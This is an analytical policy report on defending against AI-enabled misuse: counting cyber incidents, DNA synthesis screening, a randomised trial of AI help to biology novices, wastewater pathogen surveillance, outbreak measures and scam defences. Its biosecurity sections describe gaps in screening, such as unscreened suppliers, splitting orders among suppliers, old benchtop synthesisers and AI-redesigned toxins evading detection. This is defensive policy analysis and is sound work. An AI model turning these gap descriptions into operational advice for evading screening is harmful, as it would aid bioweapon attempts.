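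Testers also need to examine what a model could do if someone retrained it. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) recommends deliberately retraining open-weight models for harmful tasks to find out how dangerous they could be. Otherwise, testers might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. But even thorough testers can't predict how many people will misuse the model or whom they will attack, so defenders also need reports of real incidents.

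### Counting incidents

Bengio and colleagues also call for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI. Individual reports help other organisations defend themselves, and together they could show how often each kind of attack happens. A government could then see whether attacks become more common after a powerful model's release, or whether a new defence reduces them.

The number of recorded incidents depends on more than the number of attacks:

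*recorded incidents = attacks using AI × share noticed × share reported × share where investigators find evidence of AI*

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that attackers use AI in 1,000 attacks. Victims notice half of them and report a fifth of those, and investigators find evidence of AI in a tenth of the reported cases. The official count is ten. If investigators get better and find evidence in 30% of reported cases, the count triples to 30 although nothing else has changed. If attackers move to private models, the count could fall, because investigators would lose the developer's records.

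Companies' own figures have similar problems. Anthropic studied people who used its models for hacking and found that the share it rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in under a year. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the share would also have risen if less capable attackers had moved to open-weight models, or if Anthropic had become better at spotting serious cases.

Google's count of zero-days used in attacks avoids some of this, because it doesn't depend on identifying the model. Google recorded 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The increase is worrying, but the count can't show how much of it AI caused. Claims about exploits are a poor substitute for confirmed attacks. After PHP's maintainers released their fixes in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online. Many were probably written by AI, and security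 researchers had to check them.

Governments may soon learn little by asking victims only whether the attacker used AI. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told SiliconANGLE that he now assumes every attacker uses it in some way. An incident report would be more useful if it recorded which steps AI seems to have carried out, how quickly it did so, and what evidence supports this. Victims should also be able to answer "unknown", because they often can't tell.

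### The cost to privacy

Closing the remaining gaps would mean monitoring many people who have done nothing wrong. A cloud provider could inspect what its customers run, but those customers include hospitals with patient records, journalists protecting sources and companies with trade secrets. Many people run models privately for good reasons, as Hugging Face did to keep stolen credentials inside the company. Treating private use as suspicious would penalise such caution.

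Even an accurate detection system would mostly flag innocent people, because attackers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of them attackers, and its system catches 99% of attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 attackers and 9,999 innocent customers. If the provider automatically closed every flagged account, about 99% of the people who lost access would have done nothing wrong. Security researchers would probably be flagged more often than most, since their work resembles an attack.

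Identity checks are less intrusive than reading customers' work, but they still put privacy at risk. A provider that must verify foreign customers may have to ask every customer for proof to find out which ones are foreign. It would then hold identity documents that attackers could steal and governments could demand. Dissidents who depend on anonymity might stop using the service. Bengio and colleagues want infrastructure for identifying AI agents so that people can trace the agents' actions. This would raise similar concerns if every action could be traced to a named person.

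Some limits would reduce these drawbacks. Governments can restrict checks to very large customers, as the BIS rule does. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the trade group i2Coalition, asks the US government to let cloud providers rely on customers' own statements about the AI models they train, so that providers don't have to inspect the work. Companies can share the technical traces of an attack without sharing customer records, and incident reports can leave out victims' names. A law could also require a court order before anyone reads a customer's data, and set a date for deleting it.

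These limits make monitoring less effective. A criminal can lie in a statement or stay below a size threshold, and an attack that lasts only a few hours can end before a court issues an order. Decoys, tests of new models and shared attack traces involve much less surveillance of ordinary users, so governments have good reason to expand those first.

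## Screening DNA orders and other physical steps towards a biological weapon

An AI agent can write an exploit and run it within minutes, but a person who gets a model's advice on making a virus still has to obtain genetic material and equipment and then do delicate laboratory work. Suppliers can refuse to sell to that person, whichever model gave the advice and even if nobody can see who asked for it. The laboratory work may also fail.

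The protection this gives depends on how much AI can help people overcome these obstacles. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. AI systems now do better than PhD virologists on written questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. But a written test can't show whether a beginner who followed the answers would succeed in a laboratory.

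### A trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

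Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a stand-in that isn't known to cause disease. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

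| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but there were only nine successes in total, so the difference means very little. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6. In a survey, subject experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it. The results don't rule out that ratio of 2.25, but the forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work would be for both groups. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success,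 their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Other results suggest AI helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a clear result on the main measure would have been.

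The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often named the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. A beginner may not be able to spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows what healthy cells look like better than text does. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

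The trial could understate the danger today because it used models from mid-2025. Newer models and software built specially for biology make fewer mistakes, and people are getting better at using models. But the trial was also easier than reality, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified the DNA assembly, and let people do the tasks separately. Completing every task would not have shown that someone could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. The results also apply only to novices. A trained biologist may gain more from a model, because they can check its advice and ask better questions.

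### How a supplier checks an order

Buying DNA is probably the step where outsiders have the best chance to intervene. Biologists often send the sequence they need as text to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. Synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, for signs of dangerous use. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government issued its first guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010.

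Suppose a vaccine researcher orders a gene from a dangerous virus.

1. **The order arrives.** The sequence is a string of letters, each standing for one nucleotide, a chemical building block of DNA. Very short sequences may escape the check. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explains that suppliers following the US framework of 2024 had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides. A new US policy lowers the threshold to 50, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

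2. **Software compares the sequence with a list.** It looks for "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The gene in this example would match. Some matches pose no known risk, and the 2024 framework let suppliers exempt those.

3. **The supplier checks the customer.** Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, suggest that even a small supplier could verify an institutional email address, an affiliation and a delivery address. For riskier orders, it could ask for licences or contact the institution's biosafety officer.

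4. **A person reviews the match.** In Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an executive at a DNA supplier describes how companies like his investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence. A vaccine researcher at a known institute can usually explain the order.

5. **The supplier fills or refuses the order, and keeps a record.** Material can change hands after delivery, so guidance from the US health department's preparedness office, ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, recommends that customers also check later recipients and record the transfers.

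### Tests of screening

In one well-known test of screening, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in the name of a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. Zakaria and colleagues report that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments sufficient to reconstruct the virus's genome. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol, did little better than other suppliers, with 12 of 13 members shipping the fragments compared with 24 of 25 non-members.

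The test showed what suppliers would send, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that most novices would struggle to use it. But the result reflects badly on the customer checks as well as the software. A careful check should have raised doubts about an organisation without a laboratory, even if the sequence had matched nothing on a list.

In a 2025 study in *Science*, researchers at Microsoft and partner organisations tested whether screening software would recognise toxins that AI tools had redesigned. A redesigned protein may do the same thing as the original even though its sequence is quite different, so software that looks for similar sequences can miss it. Zakaria and colleagues write that research of this kind found such misses, and that major suppliers updated their screening in response. But in later tests on fragments of redesigned sequences, performance varied between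 programs, and detection remained difficult.

For a novice, this weakness probably matters less than the careless handling of known pathogens, because someone who ordered a redesigned toxin would still have to do more laboratory work to test it. The weakness matters more for a skilled team than for a novice.

### Orders that nobody catches

Many suppliers may not screen at all. Zakaria and colleagues cite a map by IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, on which only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. The true share is probably higher, since a company can screen without publicising it. The share of orders screened is probably higher still, because major suppliers commonly screen while smaller ones do so inconsistently, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). But researchers in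 15 African countries told IBBIS that the suppliers they used did little or no screening.

DNA suppliers have a financial reason to skip screening. Gammack writes that it is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, so a company that doesn't screen may win the customer.

Even careful suppliers see only their own orders, so if a customer spreads purchases among several companies, none of them may see anything alarming. They would have to compare orders to notice the pattern, but a customer's sequences can be valuable trade secrets. Zakaria and colleagues mention proposals for legally protected sharing of this information, as well as early software that analyzes several orders together.

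Stricter settings catch more dangerous orders but produce more false alarms, because harmless organisms share some DNA with dangerous ones and a short stretch is more likely to match by chance than a long one. As an invented example, suppose a supplier receives 5,000 orders a day, its software flags 1% of them, and each review takes half an hour. Staff then spend 25 hours a day on reviews. If a stricter setting flags 4%, they spend 100 hours, and the supplier has to raise its prices, make customers wait or review less carefully.

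Some dangerous sequences may not be on any list. From 13 October 2026, the 2024 US framework would have required suppliers to look for harmful functions as well as known dangerous sequences. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the promised guidance. The government replaced the whole framework three weeks after the deadline. Looking for harmful functions is sensible in principle, but it is often hard to tell from a sequence alone what a protein will do in the human body.

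### Machines and other materials

A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser, which makes DNA on the premises, doesn't need to order it. The new US policy requires these machines to run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) cites a *Science* article in which Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, criticises the rule for covering only newly made machines when many older ones are in use. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back older machines or offer trade-ins.

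Gronvall also notes that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Someone who starts with an existing organism may need to order little synthetic DNA. Older controls cover part of this route. Mehta and Hopkins describe US rules that restrict the transfer of certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and export controls on listed materials and technologies. These rules also depend on lists, so they share some of the weaknesses of sequence screening.

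Ordinary equipment is harder to control. Hospitals, universities and food-testing companies all buy incubators and pipettes, so a seller learns almost nothing about a buyer's intentions from such an order. It is also unclear how much the need for equipment would hinder an attacker, because the participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues had everything they needed.

### The law at the end of 2026

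| Place | Rule on screening | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of 5 November 2026 | Binding on recipients of federal life-science funding, with full effect from October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 | Not yet law; would bind all suppliers, with fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue |
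| China | No national policy | None, though some large companies screen as members of the industry consortium |

The US row is based on NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The other rows are based on Mehta and Hopkins, whose article came out in October 2026 but describes the situation in about March. They expected the EU to adopt its law in 2027.

Under the US policy, anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers, which until now have largely vouched for themselves. A researcher who violates the policy can lose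 federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

According to 王, Drew Endy of Stanford University sees the move from voluntary to verified screening as solid progress, but is unsure whether NIST will get enough money to do so much work in so little time. A future administration could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

An attacker is unlikely to have federal research funding. The executive order behind the policy, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), called for a strategy to extend screening to work that has no federal funding, and for new legislation if the government lacked the authority to do so, but the policy itself only encourages suppliers to screen everyone. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of US research on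 human pathogens has no federal funding. This understates the gap because it counts only legitimate research and leaves out people who pretend to be doing research.

Congress could close the gap. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes S. 3741, which would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen all their orders and customers. Neither that bill nor a House counterpart, H.R. 10197, had become law by 12 November.

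Mandatory screening and record-keeping have unusually broad support. An open letter in June, presented in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), called for both, and The Decoder lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories. The rules would demand little of these companies because, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* observes, the burden would fall mainly on DNA suppliers. But major US suppliers want a law too, because it would bind the competitors who undercut them. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could also favour large companies, which can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

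### Screening when attackers can use any model

A DNA supplier sees the same order whether the customer got the sequence from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Screening is therefore a good defence against open-weight models, even if users have removed their refusals or taught them the virology that developers filtered out of the training data. But some attackers could avoid screening by starting from an existing organism or using an old benchtop DNA synthesiser.

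Incomplete coverage is the greater problem with screening, since an attacker needs only one supplier who doesn't check. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened, and each of those caught a dangerous order 90% of the time, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would get the order through every time.

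Monrad and colleagues therefore also want attackers to remain unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This is hard to combine with certification, because researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, and attackers could use a public list to narrow their search to the uncertified ones.

Reporting suspicious orders can make repeated attempts risky for an attacker. If an attacker tried five suppliers that each caught 90% of dangerous orders independently, the chance of getting at least one order through would be 41%, but the chance that none of the five noticed anything would be 1 in 100,000. That second chance would be higher if the suppliers used the same software, since they would then tend to miss the same sequences. A report helps only if the authorities act on it before the attacker can use whatever another supplier has shipped. Still, unlike a hacking agent, a person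 who orders DNA has to give a name and address each time, even if they are false.

No single country's rules can cover all suppliers. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of them are in China and recommends putting screening on the agenda of US–China talks on AI. Mehta and Hopkins are more hopeful about the US acting alone. US customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers that want their business would have to follow US rules. They think this could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. But their estimate assumes rules for the whole US market, and the November policy covers only purchases made with federal grants.

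Toner thinks the adaptation buffer for novices making known pathogens has already begun, but the US policy won't take full effect until October 2027, and any EU law would come into force later still. In the summer of 2025, most novices with AI still couldn't complete the work, even in a laboratory equipped for them. No one knows how long that will remain true. Gronvall regards screening as necessary but only one measure among many, and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

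## Detecting and slowing an outbreak

If DNA screening fails and someone releases a contagious pathogen, the damage depends on how soon people notice it and how easily it spreads between people. Doctors may notice the outbreak late if the illness looks like flu, or if people infect others for months before they feel ill. Programmes that read the genetic material in sewage or nasal swabs could give an earlier warning. Respirators and cleaner air can slow the spread of many pathogens before anyone has identified them.

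### Looking for an unknown pathogen

Most existing programmes test for particular pathogens. Adalja, Cicero and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance*, compare the usual method with two broader ones.

| Method | What it can find | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect | The pathogens its designers chose | Misses everything else |
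| Hybrid capture, which uses molecular probes to pull out the genetic material of listed pathogens | Dozens of known pathogens at once | May miss anything not on the list |
| Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in the sample | In principle any pathogen, including an engineered one | Costs more, and usually takes at least several days |

For metagenomic sequencing, staff collect wastewater at a treatment plant, remove some of the bacteria and read the remaining genetic material in short fragments. Software then searches the fragments in two ways, which *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection* calls static and dynamic detection. Static detection looks for suspicious features in a sequence, such as a close match to a known pathogen or signs of engineering. Dynamic detection looks for sequences that become more common over time. Even a virus nobody has seen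 before should leave a growing trace in a city's sewage as it spreads.

Dynamic detection is more prone to errors from ordinary changes, such as rain or a holiday that empties the city, so it works best with large, stable populations. It also works better with several sites than with one. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) points out that analysts with a single site must wait for a clear upward curve, while a network can detect the same unfamiliar fragments in several places.

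An unfamiliar sequence may turn out to be harmless. In November 2025, a US network called CASPER found a mumps virus near an international airport. It matched neither the US vaccine nor the strains circulating in the country, but it exactly matched a vaccine used abroad, so the likely source was a recently vaccinated traveller. Experts have to check such findings. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that helps run the network, now uses AI models to handle the clear cases, which has cut its reviewers' work by about 80%.

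### Sensitivity and cost

Human viruses account for only about one in 10,000 of the sequences that CASPER reads, and a new virus would at first be a tiny part of that. The number of its fragments in a sample is roughly:

*fragments found = the virus's share of the genetic material × total fragments read*

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated that share in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* by combining sequencing data from four earlier studies with local infection rates. When 1% of the population caught COVID-19 in a week, the virus made up between 0.38 and 240 of every billion fragments, depending on the study. CASPER reads about a billion pairs of fragments per sample, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory, now SecureBio's detection group. The same amount of sequencing could therefore easily reveal an outbreak in one city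 and miss it in another. The sewers and the laboratory methods probably both contribute to the difference.

Grimm and colleagues then calculated what one site would have to spend each year to find 100 fragments of a virus before a given share of the population had caught it. The ranges show how much this cost varied between the studies they used.

| Virus and method | Cost to detect it by 1% infected | Cost to detect it by 0.01% infected |
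|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, reading everything | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, reading everything | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, using hybrid capture | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

Norovirus is cheaper to detect in sewage than respiratory viruses because it spreads through faeces and is plentiful there. Hybrid capture makes early detection of a respiratory virus affordable, but only if its probes target that virus or a similar one.

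Airplane wastewater may be a better place to look for emerging viruses than city sewage. In *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, McLaren (2026) reports that human viruses were typically about 13 times as abundant in pooled waste from planes at Boston's airport as in the city's wastewater, mainly because the airplane waste contained fewer sewer bacteria. If one person in 1,000 had COVID-19, detecting the virus would cost about $1,000 in sequencing per city sample and $75 per plane sample. But the comparison covers only four days of samples from one airport. Plane samples also contain waste from fewer people, so they are more likely to include none from anyone infected.

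CASPER once detected measles from a single case among more than a million people, and by March 2026 it had found measles 21 times. SecureBio cautions that nobody has counted the cases the network missed. Measles is also easier to detect than a new virus, because a few fragments are enough to recognise a known virus, while an unknown one may have to become common enough for its growth to stand out.

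### Coverage in 2026

The United States has a large wastewater testing programme, but most of it uses PCR. The national system had about 1,300 sites in June 2026, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026). Broad sequencing is much rarer. CASPER's first large data release, described in *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026), covers 1,206 samples from 27 sites over two years. Lungfish (2026), another US sequencing project, reports weekly sampling at 30 sites in 11 states. Even if none overlap, these 57 sites equal less than 5% of the national system's total.

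Between fiscal years 2020 and 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance, funding around 1,500 sites that covered about 45% of the population. Funding fell to $155 million in 2026, and the president requested $70 million for 2027. The earlier money came mostly from emergency COVID-19 funds, so a fall was predictable, but Adalja and colleagues warn that a cut on this scale would drastically reduce coverage.

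Broad sequencing need not be expensive by comparison. A programme in Houston does it for as little as $500 a sample. At two samples a week, that would be about $52,000 a year for each sewer system, or $52 million for 1,000 of them. This is an optimistic extrapolation from one city, and we can't tell from the price alone how rare a virus could be and still show up in a sample. Programmes that look specifically for engineered pathogens are still very small and mostly privately funded.

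Surveillance programmes sample people as well as sewage. SecureBio had collected over 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston by March 2026, and the CDC tests volunteers arriving at airports. Swabs help detect respiratory viruses that people shed only in small amounts in faeces.

### What a week's delay adds

A warning is useful only once it reaches someone who can act on it. CASPER's fastest result so far took seven days, from a sample on 9 March 2026 to a call to local health officials on 16 March. SecureBio thinks it could cut this to five days, and eventually to three with heavy investment, though it is raising money for that work.

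The number of people infected by the time officials hear is:

*infected when officials hear = infected when the sample is taken × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)*

Suppose a virus is spreading in a city of a million people, and the number of people infected doubles every 3.5 days. The table uses the two detection thresholds from Grimm and colleagues.

| Threshold | Infected at sampling | After 3 days | After 7 days | After 14 days |
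|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 180 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 18,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |

An extra week quadruples the number infected, from 400 to 1,600 if the system is sensitive and from 40,000 to 160,000 if it is not. The last figure would be slightly lower in reality, because the virus would begin to run out of people to infect. Officials might be able to trace the contacts of 400 people, but would be unlikely to manage it for 40,000.

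Sensitivity matters more than laboratory speed in this example. Detecting the virus at 0.01% instead of 1% gives about 23 days' more warning, while cutting the delay from seven days to three gives only four. The extra sensitivity would cost about $1.8 million a year per site, based on the study with the lowest costs for a COVID-like virus. For a slower pathogen that doubles every month, an extra week adds only about 18% to the number of infections. Sequencing may be most valuable for these slower pathogens, because a virus that spreads silently, as HIV did, could otherwise go unnoticed for years.

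Some delays arise outside the laboratory. Adalja and colleagues found that some programmes have no connection to the local officials who would have to respond, and that airport results don't always reach the nearest city. Fixing this mainly requires agreements about who shares what with whom. Once sequencing has identified a new pathogen, laboratories can design a PCR test for it, and the much larger PCR network could then map how far it has spread.

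### Slowing many pathogens at once

Health officials can use the warning to trace contacts and isolate patients, but they also need protections that work without detailed knowledge of the pathogen. The next table draws mostly on a 2022 assessment by Esvelt, an MIT biologist who co-founded SecureBio. Some of the technologies it lists may have advanced since then.

| Measure | Evidence of its effect | Readiness in 2022 |
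|---|---|---|
| Powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask | Could cut exposure to measles in a small room from 10,000 infectious units to between one and six | On sale, but a comfortable version that protects untrained wearers still had to be developed |
| Ventilation and filtration | Aircraft, with over 20 air changes an hour, were considerably safer from COVID-19 than other indoor spaces | Available, but expensive and often noisy at that level |
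| Far-ultraviolet light, which kills germs in occupied rooms | Each 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre removes about 90% of airborne germs | Lamps on sale; effect on transmission between people untested |
| Broad-acting drugs and vaccines | Useful if they cover the pathogen's family | Needed more development, and might fail against an engineered pathogen |
| Faster vaccines | Scientists can design one within a day of reading the genome | Governments aimed for a vaccine within 100 days |

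**Respirators** protect whoever wears them, so a government could first equip the workers who keep the country running. Esvelt counts just over 10% of the US population in food, water, energy, policing, healthcare and critical manufacturing. He estimates that stockpiling suitable equipment for a seventh of the population would cost under $300 a person. The figure for measles is calculated for a respirator in perfect condition, worn correctly, but workers may take theirs off to eat or talk, or infect themselves by touching the outside.

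**Ventilation and filtration** work without anyone having to remember to use them. In a room where one person steadily breathes out virus, raising the supply of fresh or filtered air from two to ten room volumes an hour cuts the average concentration of virus by about 80%, if the air is well mixed. The extra air helps less when two people talk face to face, because the virus reaches the listener before the air has mixed.

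**Far-ultraviolet light** has wavelengths of about 200 to 230 nanometres. Proteins absorb it so strongly that it hardly gets past the outermost layer of skin or the film of tears over the eye, so people may be able to stay in the room while the lamps are on. In one study Esvelt cites, hairless mice prone to skin cancer showed no effects after 66 weeks of exposure. But in 2022 one US body set a daily limit of 478 millijoules per square centimetre for skin, while the main international body's limit was 23. If lamps spread the permitted dose evenly over eight hours, removing 90% of airborne germs would take one to two minutes under the higher limit and 21 to 42 minutes under the lower one. Much of the possible benefit therefore depends on further safety studies. The lamps can also produce ozone, which buildings would have to keep at safe levels.

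Esvelt expects employers to pay for the lamps because the lamps would also prevent ordinary illness, which he estimates costs about $2,000 per US worker each year in lost output. At 2022 prices, lighting 100 square metres cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year. With ten workers in that space, the lamps would have to prevent at least half of the lost output to pay for themselves. That seems unlikely because people also catch colds at home and on the bus, so employers would probably wait for cheaper lamps.

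Vaccines arrive too late to stop a fast outbreak by themselves. Esvelt notes that the omicron variant of COVID-19 had infected a quarter of the United States 100 days after scientists sequenced it. In the example above, officials hear of the outbreak when 400 people are infected, and at the same rate of growth the virus would reach nearly everyone in about six weeks. Suppose each infected person would infect two others 3.5 days later, but respirators, cleaner air and isolation prevent 40% of those infections. The number infected would then double every 13 days. By day 100, about 73,000 people (7% of the city) would have caught the virus, and most of the others could still benefit from a vaccine. The city would have to keep up these measures while manufacturers made and distributed the doses.

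### Whether biology favours the attacker

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that "our expectations on the defensive side should be limited". He reasons that defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people while the pathogen is already spreading, so much of the damage will be done before they respond unless they are extremely quick. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defence might keep up. He supports work on early detection, far-ultraviolet light, protective equipment and vaccines, and thinks technology could eventually shift the balance towards defence. Until then, he wants to rely mainly on preventive safeguards.

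The omicron figures support him on speed, and so does Esvelt, who thinks medical treatments can't be a reliable defence. But relying on prevention is a weaker answer once capable open-weight models are available, and DNA screening also has gaps. If prevention can fail, the limits of outbreak defence are also a reason to start building it earlier.

Esvelt is more optimistic, given the same facts. He thinks early warning, protective equipment for essential workers and germ-killing light could make a country virtually immune to such attacks. He would address the coordination problem by doing most of the work beforehand. If a school's air filter is already running, nobody has to make an emergency decision to use it. An attacker also can't easily design a virus to get past a filter, though they might be able to design one that resists a drug.

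Measures that only partly slow the spread of a disease can still achieve a lot, because their effect compounds with each round of infection. If each infected person infects two others, 100 new infections become 25,600 after eight rounds, or four weeks in the example. If cleaner air prevents a quarter of infections, the number is about 2,560. Preventing half would stop the growth.

The main uncertainty is whether installed measures would prevent a quarter or a half of infections. Killing germs in a test chamber doesn't establish that, since people also infect each other at home, in cars and in close conversation. Esvelt proposed switching on lamps in a random half of an organisation's buildings and testing the occupants for infections over a year. Even if the results were good, he doubts that current lamps alone could contain a pathogen as contagious as measles. If each person would infect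 12 others, preventing half of those infections still leaves six. Air treatment would also do nothing against a virus that spreads through blood or sex.

So Amodei is probably right that attackers have the advantage today, when few buildings have such protection and vaccines take months. Esvelt gives good reasons to think the advantage could shrink, but his phrase "virtually immune" goes well beyond his evidence.

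### Fitting the work into the adaptation buffer

Nobody knows how much of the adaptation buffer is left for novices making known pathogens, but some of these defences could plausibly be ready within a year or so. Laboratories already know how to do broad sequencing, so a government could pay for it at existing wastewater sites. Hospitals can buy respirators and air filters now. Health departments could agree in advance who will receive a warning and how they will respond.

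Far-ultraviolet light would take longer to deploy. The transmission trial alone would last a year, and regulators would need the safety studies before raising the exposure limits. Builders would then have to fit lamps in millions of rooms. New broad-acting drugs also need clinical trials, which often take years. A government that waits for evidence that an open-weight model can guide a novice through making a virus would probably be too late to put these slower defences in place, though it might still have time to stockpile respirators.

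## Stopping fraud, impersonation and fake sexual images

Fraud and fake sexual images do far less damage than a pandemic would, though they can ruin individual lives. They are worth studying because tools for cloning voices and faking pictures were freely available early, and banks, phone companies and governments have since set up sector-wide defences. Several years of loss figures show how well some of these defences have worked. These figures cover all scams, whether or not they involved AI, because victims rarely know how a scammer produced a voice or a message.

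### One scam from advert to withdrawal

Suppose a retired teacher in Britain sees an online advert in which a well-known financial journalist recommends an investment. She leaves her phone number, and a scammer using a clone of the journalist's voice calls her and talks her into sending £20,000. The receiving account belongs to a money mule, someone who lets criminals move money through their account. The mule passes the money on, and an accomplice withdraws it.

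| Step | Who can stop it | How | How the scammer may get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert | The platform | Checking advertisers, removing fake adverts | Opening a new account |
| Call | The phone company | Verifying that callers are entitled to the number they display, cutting off scammers' lines | Using a genuine number or a messaging app |
| Payment details | The teacher and her bank | Checking the payee's name, calling back on a number found independently | Giving her an excuse for the unfamiliar name |
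| Payment | Her bank | Delaying unusual payments and questioning her | Starting with small sums, coaching her to lie |
| Arrival | The mule's bank | Freezing the account | Moving the money within minutes |
| Withdrawal | The next bank or a cryptocurrency exchange | Tracing and freezing the money | Taking cash or sending it abroad |

None of these measures requires anyone to recognise the voice as fake.

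The scam resembles real ones. CNA's *Overall scam cases, losses in Singapore fall in first half of 2026* (2026) describes adverts that impersonated a university and an online broker to offer free investment tips. People who responded ended up in WhatsApp groups where one scammer posed as a mentor and others posed as ordinary members and praised the advice.

Payee-name checks compare the name the customer types with the one on the receiving account. They work best when the victim means to pay someone genuine, such as a solicitor, but a scammer has substituted a different account number. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, shows that such scams made up just under a quarter of losses in 2025, down from over half in 2020. They include impersonation of bank staff, police and company bosses, where a cloned voice should be especially useful. The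 fall suggests that ordinary payment checks can remain effective against better impersonation, although some scammers may simply have moved to other scams.

The checks help much less if the victim believes the payee is genuine, as the teacher does. Losses from fake investments, purchases, romances and advance fees rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million. UK Finance notes that people who trust the payee tend to ignore warnings, and that investment scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual. A name check is also useless if scammers can choose the name it displays. Singapore's PayNow payment system stopped allowing nicknames on 6 June 2026 for this reason, according to Berita Harian's *Golongan 20-49 tahun paling ramai jadi mangsa tipu separuh pertama 2026* (2026).

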